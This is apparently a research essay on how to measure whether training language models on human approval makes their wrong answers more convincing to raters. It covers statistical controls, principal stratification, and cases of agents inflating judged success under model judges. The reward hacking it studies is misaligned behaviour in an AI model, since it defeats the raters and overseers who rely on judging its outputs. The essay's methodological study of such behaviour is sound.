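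Telling people how common a target is may be enough to change how often they miss it. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. The students knew the proportion of cancerous cells before each block and received feedback only during practice. When the proportion was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average.

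More raters did not help there. If each person independently catches 48.9% of targets, a majority of three catches

3 × 0.489² − 2 × 0.489³ = 48.4%.

Epping and colleagues found the same pattern in their data, where the miss rate at 10% prevalence rose as they pooled more verdicts. A majority vote in a rater study can likewise amplify a bias that most raters share.

#### Tests with AI outputs

A test with AI-made material gave a more reassuring result. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) asked 1,006 people to judge 20 political speeches each, of which 4 were fabricated for some participants and 16 for the others. Participants received no feedback and were not told how many speeches were fabricated. The fabrication rate had no significant effect on overall accuracy. But overall accuracy counts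 both believing a fabrication and doubting a real speech as errors. A change in criterion moves these errors in opposite directions, so overall accuracy can stay level while the false-positive rate changes.

Expectations can also affect how thoroughly a reviewer checks. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had a language model check the nine figures in each brief against company filings. When the prompt understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the model checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. Lijo cautions that the experiment is not direct evidence about people.

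Lijo's mathematical model gives a reason to expect something similar from people who choose how long to check. In the model, a reviewer who knows the error rate stops when further checking is no longer worth the time. If errors are common enough to be worth checking for, the share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted then stays at a fixed level, q†, whatever the share of wrong outputs, q. The false-positive rate is therefore

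f = q† / q.

When q† is 10%, the false-positive rate is 20% if half the outputs are wrong and 40% if a quarter are. The rate doubles even though the errors are no harder to find. A fixed time limit weakens this effect only if raters use all their time.

#### Keeping the share of errors equal

It is easier to control how many errors raters see than to train them out of the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempted remedies. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Pay can help, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that a target's frequency affected people more than the reward for finding it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence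 targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to lapses of attention, so short sessions and regular breaks may be worth trying.

If the outputs from all arms are mixed in one sequence, raters will have the same expectations of every arm, provided they can't recognize an arm by its style. Researchers can also choose the questions so that about half the outputs each rater sees are wrong, much as Wen and colleagues did in their main experiments.

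Practice and check items should have the same balance of correct and incorrect answers as the other items raters judge. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, 290 people labelled cell images on a crowdsourcing app, with feedback on some of the images. In all conditions, 20% of the images without feedback were cancerous. When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous too, people missed about 35–40% of cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10–15% of healthy ones. Raising the share among the feedback images to 50% reduced misses and increased false alarms. Adding obvious errors to test raters' attention could likewise lead them to miss fewer errors and raise more false alarms.

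Even a shift that affects both arms equally can change the difference between them in percentage points. Suppose raters become more lenient by 0.5 on the z scale. Rates of 65% and 47% become 81% and 66%, so the difference shrinks from 18 points to 15. So if half the outputs in a test are wrong, we can't infer from it exactly how large the difference would be in ordinary use, where errors may be rarer.

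### The contrast and its margin of error

If the false-positive rate is 40% for the starting policy, 65% for the approval arm and 47% for the correctness arm, the approval arm's rise exceeds the correctness arm's by (65 − 40) − (47 − 40) = 18 points. The starting rate cancels only if it is the same in both brackets, which requires judging all three policies on the same questions. This can fail when researchers compare each trained policy with the starting policy separately, because each pair has its own set of questions that both policies answered wrongly. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiments, the starting policy's false-positive rate was 41.0% when compared with one approval arm and 46.7% when compared with the other. If the starting rate were 40% in the approval comparison and 46% in the correctness comparison, the excess would appear to be (65 − 40) − (47 − 46) = 24 points, although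 the trained policies' rates would still differ by only 18.

With n independent wrong answers from each arm, the 95% margin of error for the difference is approximately

1.96 × √[f_A(1 − f_A)/n + f_C(1 − f_C)/n].

If the error rates are 65% and 47%, a difference of 18 points, then 100 wrong answers per arm give a margin of 13.5 points and a 95% interval from about 4.5 to 31.5 points. With 80 answers per arm, the margin is about 15 points. With 64, roughly the number available in Wen and colleagues' correctness comparison, it is about 17 points, and the interval barely excludes zero. A study needs about 115 wrong answers per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 18 points at the usual 5% level, and nearly 400 for a difference of 10 points.

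Using the same questions for both arms can narrow the interval, because some questions produce convincing errors whichever policy answers them. Suppose both policies fail the same 100 questions. Raters accept both wrong answers on 40 questions, only the approval arm's on 25, only the correctness arm's on 7, and neither on 28. The rates are still 65% and 47%, but the difference now depends on the 32 questions where the verdicts disagree. Its margin is

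1.96 × √(25 + 7 − 18²/100) = 10.5 points.

#### Repeated verdicts on one question or by one rater

These calculations treat every verdict as independent, but verdicts on the same answer tend to agree. If m people judge each answer and the correlation between their verdicts is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

relative to the same number of independent verdicts. With five people per answer and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so 500 verdicts carry about as much information as 227 independent ones. Verdicts by one person are also related, because some people are more lenient than others.

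A mixed model can handle both kinds of clustering at once. For wrong answers from the two trained arms, a simple version is

log-odds of acceptance = α + β · approval arm + rater effect + question effect.

The approval-arm term is 1 for the approval arm and 0 for the correctness arm. The rater effect captures how lenient each rater is, and the question effect captures how convincing the errors on each question tend to be. The model estimates how much these effects vary and includes that variation in the uncertainty of β. Researchers should also let β differ between raters and between questions, since approval training may fool some raters much more than others. Ten raters are too few to estimate well how much β varies between raters.

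The model's result is easier to understand as percentages than as an odds ratio. Acceptance rates of 65% and 47% for wrong answers give an odds ratio of 2.1, which a reader could mistake for a doubling of the false-positive rate. Adding right answers to the model, with their own approval-arm effect, tests whether the extra acceptance is specific to wrong answers.

Simpler methods often handle only one source of clustering. Groh and colleagues clustered their standard errors by participant. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) clustered by error when it compared how often model reviewers detected 145 known errors in manuscripts. Wen and colleagues' paired t-tests compared each rater's error rate on the two policies. Those tests account for differences between raters but not for the choice of questions, so their results generalize better to new raters than to new questions.

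### Training runs as the unit of replication

Researchers need to train several policies on the approval reward to support a claim about that reward. A thousand ratings of one policy may establish that this particular policy fools people, but they can't show what would have happened if researchers had trained it again.

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, took account of this variation when they trained agents to operate a computer. In three pairs of repeated runs, success on test tasks had a pooled standard deviation of about 2.0 points. A difference between two single runs would therefore have a standard error of 2.8 points. Averaging the difference over six combinations of starting model and application reduced it to

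2.0 × √(2/6) = 1.15 points.

False-positive rates may vary more or less than this between runs, and a study has to measure that variation for itself.

An exact permutation test treats each run as one observation. Suppose three approval runs have false-positive rates of 61%, 65% and 69%, and three correctness runs have 44%, 47% and 50%. The mean rates differ by 18 points. If the choice of reward made no difference, any three of the six rates would be equally likely to have come from the approval arm. The test lists all 20 ways of dividing the runs into two groups of three and counts those whose means differ by at least 18 points in either direction. Only the actual division and the same division with the groups swapped qualify, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20 = .10, which isn't significant at the 5% level even though every approval run has a higher rate than every correctness run.

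| Runs per arm | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | .33 |
| 3 | 20 | .10 |
| 4 | 70 | .029 |
| 5 | 252 | .008 |

A t-test on the same six rates gives a p-value of about .003, but it assumes that the rates of different runs follow a normal distribution, and three values per arm are too few to check this. A mixed model with a run effect has a similar weakness, because it has to estimate the variation between runs from very few runs.

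Extra runs require more training but not necessarily more ratings. Suppose false-positive rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, and raters can judge 500 wrong answers per arm. If all 500 in each arm come from one run, the 95% margin for the difference between rewards is about 15 points. If 100 come from each of five runs, it is about 9 points. With only one run per arm, researchers also couldn't calculate the margin from their own data, because they couldn't estimate how much runs vary.

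### Judged success and true success in SeekJudge

Experiments with model judges often report the gap between judged and true success instead of a false-positive rate. Wan and colleagues recorded two verdicts on every training attempt by agents that started from Qwen3-VL-8B, one from the reward model and one from the test environment's rules for checking task completion. They compared how much the success rate under each verdict rose over 75 training steps, averaged over three applications.

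| Training reward | Rise in judged success (points) | Rise in rule-measured success (points) | Excess rise (points) | Judged minus rule-measured success at the end (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | 17.7 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 12.4 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | −13.9 |
| Rules | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 0 |

CUAJudge, SeekJudge and OS-Themis are model judges. The result for CUAJudge is a clear warning, because five-sixths of the rise in judged success was not matched by a rise under the rules. The 1.3-point difference between SeekJudge and OS-Themis is too small to rank them. It is less than one standard error if the excess rise varies between runs about as much as success on the training tasks does.

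This excess differs from f_A − f_C. For a judge that accepts a share t of successes and a share f of failures, subtracting the true success rate c from the approval formula gives

judged success − true success = (1 − c) · f − c · (1 − t).

The gap is thus the percentage of all attempts that are accepted failures minus the percentage that are rejected successes, so it depends on how often the agent succeeds as well as on the judge's error rates. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its successes and 40% of its failures. The gap is 15 points. After training, the agent succeeds 70% of the time, and the judge still accepts 90% of its successes but now accepts 60% of its failures. The gap falls to 11 points, although the false-positive rate has risen by 20 points.

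OS-Themis is an example of how the gap can mislead. This judge accepted fewer attempts than the rules did throughout training, so part of the 2.9-point excess may come from successes that it stopped rejecting. With CUAJudge, the final gap was 17.7 points, so at least 17.7% of all attempts passed the judge but failed under the rules.

The rules are also an imperfect measure of success. In a separate collection of about 1,000 attempts, their verdicts differed from another model judge's on 71, and a person who didn't know which verdict was which agreed with the judge on 48 of those. Some of the excess rise may be real successes that the rules counted as failures. SeekJudge also had an advantage in this comparison because Wan and colleagues had calibrated its reward on about 1,000 attempts labelled by the same rules.

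The zero for the rule-trained agent is true by construction because its reward and the measure of true success are the same verdict. We therefore can't infer from it how many of that agent's failures a model judge would accept. To use this agent as a control, Wan and colleagues would also need to run CUAJudge on its attempts.

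## When the two policies differ in ability

The false-positive rate covers only wrong answers, and training affects which answers are wrong. A correctness-trained policy that has learned to solve more problems makes different errors from the approval-trained policy. Raters may find those errors easier or harder to catch for reasons unrelated to persuasion.

### How ability changes the false-positive rate

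Suppose raters accept 20% of obvious errors and 60% of subtle ones. On 100 questions, the starting policy makes 30 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, so raters accept 6 + 12 = 18 of its 50 wrong answers, or 36%. Correctness training fixes most of the obvious errors but few of the subtle ones, leaving 6 obvious and 16 subtle. On average, raters accept 1.2 + 9.6 = 10.8 of these 22 wrong answers, or 49%. The acceptance rate for wrong answers rises by 13 points even though no error became more convincing.

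Now suppose the approval-trained policy solves no more problems than the starting policy but presents every error more persuasively, which raises raters' acceptance of both kinds of error by 13 points.

| | Obvious errors (share accepted) | Subtle errors (share accepted) | False-positive rate | Wrong and accepted, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 30 (20%) | 20 (60%) | 36% | 18 |
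| Correctness arm | 6 (20%) | 16 (60%) | 49% | 10.8 |
| Approval arm | 30 (33%) | 20 (73%) | 49% | 24.5 |

The two trained arms have the same false-positive rate, so f_A − f_C is zero and the comparison hides the exploitation completely. If s_A and s_C are the shares of each arm's errors that are subtle, the bias in this example is

0.4 · (s_A − s_C) = 0.4 · (0.40 − 0.73) = −0.13,

where 0.4 is the gap between the acceptance rates for subtle and obvious errors. The bias is negative whenever the correctness arm has the larger share of subtle errors, as we would expect if correctness training mainly removes careless mistakes.

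The bias can also go the other way. Raters reject 80% of obvious errors but only 40% of subtle ones, so an approval reward discourages obvious errors more strongly. Suppose approval training leaves 10 obvious and 20 subtle errors, while correctness training reduces both kinds in proportion, to 18 and 12. If raters still accept 20% of obvious errors and 60% of subtle ones, the false-positive rates are 47% for the approval arm and 36% for the correctness arm. The approval arm's rate is 11 points higher because its training removed only obvious errors, but the difference could be mistaken for evidence that it learned to present errors more convincingly. Raters accept 14 of its wrong answers, down from 18 for the starting policy.

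The last column of the table avoids the selection problem because every question counts towards it, but it reflects both ability and persuasion. The approval arm has 13.7 more accepted errors than the correctness arm, and 7.2 of those would remain even if its errors were no more convincing than the starting policy's. Researchers should report this column because it measures how many errors raters accept, but it can't replace the false-positive rate in a test for exploitation.

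### Principal stratification

Medical researchers have the same problem when they study quality of life in a trial where some patients die. If a treatment saves very ill people, they may lower the average quality of life among treated survivors, even though the treatment harmed nobody. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but the survivors may differ because treatment affects who survives. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) therefore warns that a simple comparison of survivors does not give a causal effect.

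In 2002, the statisticians Frangakis and Rubin proposed principal stratification, which groups patients by what would happen to them under both treatments. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* calls the four groups always-survivors, protected (they survive only if treated), harmed (they survive only if untreated) and never-survivors. Only always-survivors would have a quality of life to measure both with and without treatment. In an example from *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, this group's average score is 900 with treatment and 700 without, so the effect is 200.

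In a rater study, questions correspond to patients. A wrong answer corresponds to survival, because raters can make a false-positive error only on a wrong answer. The both-wrong set corresponds to the always-survivors. The table below uses the first example, under the assumption that the correctness arm's 22 errors are on questions the approval arm also gets wrong, with errors of the same kind.

| Questions | Number | Approval arm's false-positive rate | Correctness arm's false-positive rate |
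|---|---|---|---|
| Both arms wrong | 22 | 62% | 49% |
| Only the approval arm wrong | 28 | 39% | – |
| Only the correctness arm wrong | 0 | – | – |
| Both arms right | 50 | – | – |

On the items both policies got wrong, the difference is 13 points, which is exactly how much more convincing approval training made the errors. The approval-trained policy's other 28 errors are mostly obvious, and including them had lowered its overall rate to 49%.

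A medical trial can't usually identify the always-survivors, because each patient receives only one treatment. Even if researchers assume treatment never kills anyone, the treated survivors include both always-survivors and protected patients. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) notes that random assignment alone can't determine the effect among always-survivors, although Zhang and Rubin showed in 2003 how to calculate a range for it. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects that such effects concern an unknown group and depend on assumptions that no experiment could refute.

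Language model researchers can run both policies on every question and identify the questions both get wrong. A rater still judges only one answer to each question, but which answer the rater sees doesn't affect the question's group. This makes the both-wrong set a much more reliable basis for comparison than its medical counterpart.

### Finding the both-wrong set when answers vary

Policies usually sample their answers, so the same policy may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. If the arms answer a question correctly with probabilities p_A and p_C, and researchers take one answer from each, the question enters the both-wrong set with probability

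(1 − p_A)(1 − p_C).

If each arm answers once, a question that each arm misses 90% of the time has an 81% chance of entering the set of questions both arms miss. A question that the approval arm misses 20% of the time and the correctness arm misses 5% of the time has only a 1% chance. The set therefore consists mostly of hard questions.

Taking more samples per question allows easier questions to be included. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers per problem from each of 15 language models. To measure how well other models caught the errors, they used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once. With 64 samples, a policy that misses a question 5% of the time has a 96% chance of giving at least one wrong answer. Raters need to judge only one wrong answer from each arm, so the extra samples add little work for them.

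This method gives a rare mistake the same weight as one the policy makes every time. To reflect how often errors occur, researchers can instead collect ordinary wrong answers from the approval arm and weight each by 1 − p_C, the chance that the correctness arm also misses the question. They weight the correctness arm's wrong answers by 1 − p_A, the chance that the approval arm misses the question. This estimates the same rates as a both-wrong set with one sample per arm, but it uses more of the ratings. Medical researchers use a similar weighting, but they must predict each patient's group from characteristics such as age.

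Faulty labels also matter more when errors are rare. If a policy is right 95% of the time and the answer checker marks 1% of the right answers wrong, about 16% of the answers marked wrong are actually right.

The both-wrong set also shrinks as the correctness arm improves. In Wen and colleagues' control experiment, the starting policy and the approval arm had probably both missed about 64 of the 160 questions. If the correctness arm solved a quarter of those, only 48 would remain, and the margin of error for comparing 65% with 47% would grow from about 17 to 20 points. Wen and colleagues do not say which questions they used to calculate the correctness arm's false-positive rate. If they used all of its wrong answers, the selection problem fully applies.

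### What the both-wrong set leaves unsolved

Two policies can both answer a question incorrectly while one comes closer to a correct answer. In one programming example from Wen and colleagues, the starting policy's program passed none of the APPS tests and failed the rater's first test. The approval arm's program was also wrong, but it passed 26.8% of the APPS tests and all four that the rater wrote, so some of its extra persuasiveness may have come from real improvement. That explanation is unlikely in the example described earlier, where the approval arm's program convinced the rater despite passing fewer APPS tests than the starting policy's.

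The same problem can hide exploitation if the correctness arm fails hard questions by smaller margins. If correctness training had turned the six remaining obvious errors in the 22-question example into subtle ones, the correctness arm's false-positive rate on the both-wrong set would be 60%, and the 13-point difference would shrink to 2 points.

Researchers can control for part of this by comparing only questions on which both arms give the same wrong answer. In the QuALITY experiments, each question had only one wrong option, so two arms that were both wrong always gave the same answer. Shared wrong answers are still common when there are more options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option about 60% of the time,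 compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed more often, and two closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Two arms trained from the same starting policy may therefore share many wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed the same legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

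If the two policies' responses are compared only when their final answers match, the responses can differ only in reasoning and presentation. But this comparison would miss cases where a policy exploits raters through its choice of answer, such as by learning to pick the wrong option that sounds most reasonable.

The both-wrong set may also overrepresent hard questions. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different families made identical errors on the hardest questions. The set may therefore contain many common misconceptions and few careless slips, so a difference measured on it may not apply to the errors people meet in ordinary use. Approval training might do most of its harm on easier questions, which the set excludes because the correctness arm always solves them.

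The starting policy can serve as the comparison for questions that the approval arm missed and the control arm got right. In the example, the starting policy had also missed 28 of these questions. Raters accepted 39% of the approval arm's answers to those 28 and 26% of the starting policy's, again a difference of 13 points. This comparison doesn't control for the general effects of training, but a similar difference on both groups of questions would suggest that the result isn't limited to hard ones.

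### Other ways to adjust for ability

#### Comparing versions with equal accuracy

Researchers can choose saved versions of the two arms that answer the same share of questions correctly. Errors are then equally common in both arms, but the kinds of errors can still differ. The arm with 10 obvious and 20 subtle errors and the arm with 18 obvious and 12 subtle errors are both 70% accurate, yet their false-positive rates differ by 11 points without any error becoming more convincing. Even after matching for accuracy, researchers still need the both-wrong set, which contains the questions both arms answer incorrectly.

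Matching the two policies on accuracy can also defeat the purpose of the control. Approval training barely changed correctness in the human-rater study, so a correctness-trained policy with the same accuracy would probably come from very early in training. It would be almost the same as the starting policy and would no longer control for sharpening or other effects of reinforcement learning.

It may be better to start both arms from a policy that correctness training has already brought close to its limit. Further correctness training would then improve ability very little, so the arms may stay closer in accuracy over the same number of steps. But approval training may affect a well-trained policy differently from an ordinary starting policy. It may also lower accuracy, in which case the arms could still differ in ability.

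#### Weighting by question difficulty

Another method is to calculate each arm's false-positive rate separately for easy and hard questions, then average the rates with the same weights for both arms. This removes any bias from one arm having a larger share of its errors on hard questions. The table splits the errors from the first example by difficulty and gives each level half the weight.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Unweighted rate | Weighted rate |
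|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 20 obvious, 5 subtle: 28% | 10 obvious, 15 subtle: 44% | 36% | 36% |
| Correctness arm | 2 obvious, 4 subtle: 47% | 4 obvious, 12 subtle: 50% | 49% | 48% |

Weighting removes less than 1 of the 13 points. Correctness training removed obvious errors at both levels, so the remaining errors are subtler even among questions of equal difficulty. The method works only if difficulty predicts how easy the errors are to catch, and Zhou, Xu and colleagues found little sign of this with model judges. They measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all 15 models. Judges recognized right answers more often on easier problems, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty.

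A question's difficulty can also differ between models and raters. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested people and language models on Dutch word puzzles. Models generally did better on the puzzles that people found easier, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all three human judgements got wrong. Researchers who use difficulty weights should therefore measure how hard the questions are for people like their raters. If they use a model's success rate instead, it should come from the starting policy or from unrelated models, because training changes the arms' success rates.

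#### Having experts grade the errors

Experts can grade how subtle each error is without knowing which policy produced it. They should have the gold answer and plenty of time, and grade the flaw itself, such as whether an argument contradicts itself or a program fails on ordinary inputs. If they instead grade how likely a rater is to miss the error, they are partly predicting the result the study is supposed to measure.

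Comparing the arms only on errors with the same grade can remove the effect under study, because training partly determines which errors fall into each grade. Suppose the starting policy makes 30 obvious and 20 subtle errors. After approval training, 20 of the obvious errors have become subtle, and the policy doesn't solve any more questions. It now makes 10 obvious and 40 subtle errors, and its false-positive rate rises from 36% to 52%. Raters still accept 20% of obvious errors and 60% of subtle ones, so a comparison within grades would show no change.

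The grades are more useful as a second outcome on the both-wrong set. If the approval-trained policy makes subtler errors than the correctness-trained policy on the same questions, the approval reward may have favoured errors that are hard to find. If the errors are similar but raters accept more of them from the approval-trained policy, the more likely cause is how that policy presents its answers.

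### Are abler models' errors harder to catch?

The likely direction of the bias depends on whether the errors that more capable models still make are harder for people to catch. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, all released between 2020 and 2023. Early models often failed to give a usable answer, while later ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer. This change alone could raise a false-positive rate, since raters should easily reject a response with no answer.

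The study also asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge whether models' outputs were correct. They often accepted wrong answers, even on easy questions. Their judgments were reasonably reliable only for easy additions and for anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, probably because people can check those quickly. The main results break these mistakes down by question difficulty, not by model strength, so they are good evidence that human checking is unreliable but don't show that it gets worse as models improve.

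Zhou, Xu and colleagues directly tested the effect of model strength, but used language models as judges. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The trend was similar for nearly all judges and in all three subject areas. Stronger models made fewer surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. They were more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

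This result may not fully apply to people. The models differed in family and training as well as ability, so some of the stronger ones may also have been more polished or had more training on approval. Model judges may also accept an error because they would make it themselves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues observed that judges often work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are judging. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share more of their wrong answers, which would make a strong model's errors look right to another strong model, though a person with different knowledge might notice them.

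That human advantage may shrink, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), which studied how people judge answers from an AI system they know is usually but not always right. In one experiment, people became more confident in the system's answers after researching online, even when those answers were wrong. The researchers also reanalysed earlier, more optimistic results and concluded that the human judges had probably benefited from knowing things the models did not. As models learn more, people will have fewer chances to catch errors this way.

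Studies of AI agents also suggest that people miss subtle errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people overlooked small but important mistakes in a computer-using agent's record of its work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervising coding agents ran tests and inspected outputs but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. These findings make it plausible that subtler errors are harder to catch, but the studies concern tasks and methods of supervision more than differences between stronger and weaker models.

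Raters may also miss a more capable model's errors because they are rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that checking highly accurate output can take more resources for this reason. A rater study can largely remove this effect by mixing the arms' outputs in one sequence with a fixed share of errors. Any remaining difference is then more likely to come from the errors themselves.

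The correctness arm in Wen and colleagues' study is the closest to a direct test with people. It solved more problems than the starting policy, and its false-positive rate rose much less than the approval arm's. If greater ability makes errors harder to catch, it would have raised the correctness arm's rate and narrowed the gap between the arms. The correctness arm's greater ability is therefore unlikely to explain the programming result. On the reading task, the many "unsure" verdicts could have lowered the correctness arm's rate enough to hide any increase caused by greater ability.

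## When the two policies differ in style

Two policies can be equally good at a task and still write very differently. A rater with three minutes reacts to length, layout and tone as well as the answer, so these differences can raise or lower either policy's false-positive rate. Style here means anything that could change in an output without changing its answer, claims or mistakes.

### What a correctness reward does to explanations

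A reward based only on the final answer gives the same credit whether the derivation is clear, muddled or missing. The writing still changes, because training reinforces any habit that happens to accompany right answers, and only the KL penalty keeps the explanations close to the starting policy's style.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested how this affects human raters. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths and rewarded only the final answer. The model's explanations grew longer because it began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training, the explanations became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

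The researchers then gave solutions to 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each one. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each version of the model. The contractors could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones when the solutions came from the model before it was trained, but they were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve.

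This result doesn't say which way the false-positive rate moved. With equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, raters' accuracy is

½ · [t + (1 − f)],

where t is the share of right solutions they accept and f the false-positive rate. If t is 90% and f is 20%, accuracy is 85%. It falls to 75% if baffled raters reject more of everything, so that t drops to 60% and f to 10%. It also falls to 75% if t stays at 90% and f rises to 40%. Illegible writing would lower the correctness arm's false-positive rate in one case and double it in the other.

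Both are plausible. In Wen and colleagues' study, raters on the reading task often answered "unsure" when an argument was poor, while raters on the programming task who couldn't follow a tangled program relied on tests that it passed. Kirchner and colleagues told contractors to judge the solution instead of the final answer, so some apparent mistakes may have been fair objections to bad reasoning behind a right answer.

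More recent evidence uses language models as the readers. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected about 84,000 reasoning traces from 12 models and showed growing portions of each trace to much weaker models, which then tried to finish the problem. Traces from more accurate models tended to help the weaker ones less (correlation −0.39, or −0.37 after adjusting for length). GPT-OSS-120B, for example, ranked first for accuracy and eleventh for helpfulness. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness.

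The study compares models that differ in much more than their reward, and it uses only traces that led to right answers. It therefore supports the general worry that accuracy and legibility don't always go together, but it can't show how often a person would accept these models' errors.

#### Training for checkable solutions

To remedy this, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model, which they call the prover, together with a small verifier model. In its helpful role, the prover had to convince the verifier with correct solutions, and in its sneaky role, with incorrect ones. The verifier learned to tell the correct solutions from the incorrect ones, and the process repeated over several rounds. By the end, contractors judged the helpful solutions as accurately as those from before training, but the prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only on correctness. Kim and Lee (2026),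 in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the prover's accuracy at 60% and the correctness-only model's at 80%.

The helpful role could be a useful control for a rater study. In one version of the reward, a right solution gets the verifier's score and a wrong one gets a fixed low value, so the policy practises explaining but gains nothing from making a mistake more convincing. Kirchner and colleagues found that this version trained less well than one that put convincingness first. Their prover also used the same weights for both roles, so its mistakes in the helpful role might reflect what it learned in the sneaky one. To avoid this, a control should train only the helpful role.

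### Confidence and lost abstentions

Correctness training can also make answers sound more confident. A guess with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.1, while "I don't know" gets 0, so a policy that always guesses gets more reward than one that admits when it doesn't know.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs, and asked each version of the model to state its confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

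| | Accuracy, training task | Calibration error, training task | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The correctness reward improved calibration on the training task because the model got more answers right, not because it became more cautious. Calibration seems to have worsened on the other datasets. The calibration scores, 0.37 on the training task and 0.46 on the other datasets, almost exactly match the shares of wrong answers, so a model that claimed complete certainty every time would get the same scores. Most of the overconfidence was there before training, when the same arithmetic puts average confidence at roughly 93%.

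In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), correctness training raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on competition maths from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the model became more confident even when it was wrong. Neither experiment shows that people accepted more errors as a result. A rater sees the model's confidence only if it affects the wording of the answer.

Raters can more easily see when a model has stopped declining to answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on maths problems and told them to answer "I don't know" when they didn't know. They tested them on problems that had become unanswerable, for example because a necessary number was missing. After ordinary correctness training, the models almost never declined to answer. The researchers repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable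 ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward.

| Model | Declined after ordinary training | Declined after training with 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% |

The remedy worked for the three larger models but lowered their accuracy by up to 5 points on most of the answerable benchmarks. It didn't remove the incentive to guess on hard problems that have an answer, because declining them still earned no reward.

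A policy's false-positive rate can rise when it abstains less often, even if its errors are no more convincing. Suppose a policy fails 50 questions, declining to answer 20 and giving wrong answers to 30, of which raters accept 12. If the researchers count abstentions as wrong outputs, the rate is 12 out of 50, or 24%. Correctness training then replaces the 20 abstentions with wrong guesses, and raters accept 8 of them. The rate rises to 20 out of 50, or 40%, although raters also accepted 40% of the wrong answers before. This would raise f_C and hide part of the difference between the arms.

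Researchers can avoid this by calculating the rate only on questions that both arms attempted and got wrong, and reporting abstentions separately. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) similarly compares accuracy only on questions that both models attempted.

They can also change the reward so that a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes this as a common formulation. Answering then pays only if the chance of being right, p, satisfies

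p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1 the policy should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%, and with λ = 3 when it is above 75%. However, a policy that declines a question on every attempt gets the same reward each time and learns nothing from that question. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) warns that such training can collapse. It favours a reward like Damani and colleagues', which subtracts the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. That reward lets the policy answer every question and still express doubt.

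### Is style a nuisance or the mechanism?

Style can therefore raise or lower the correctness arm's false-positive rate. Researchers could try to hold style constant, but they disagree about whether this would correct the comparison or spoil it.

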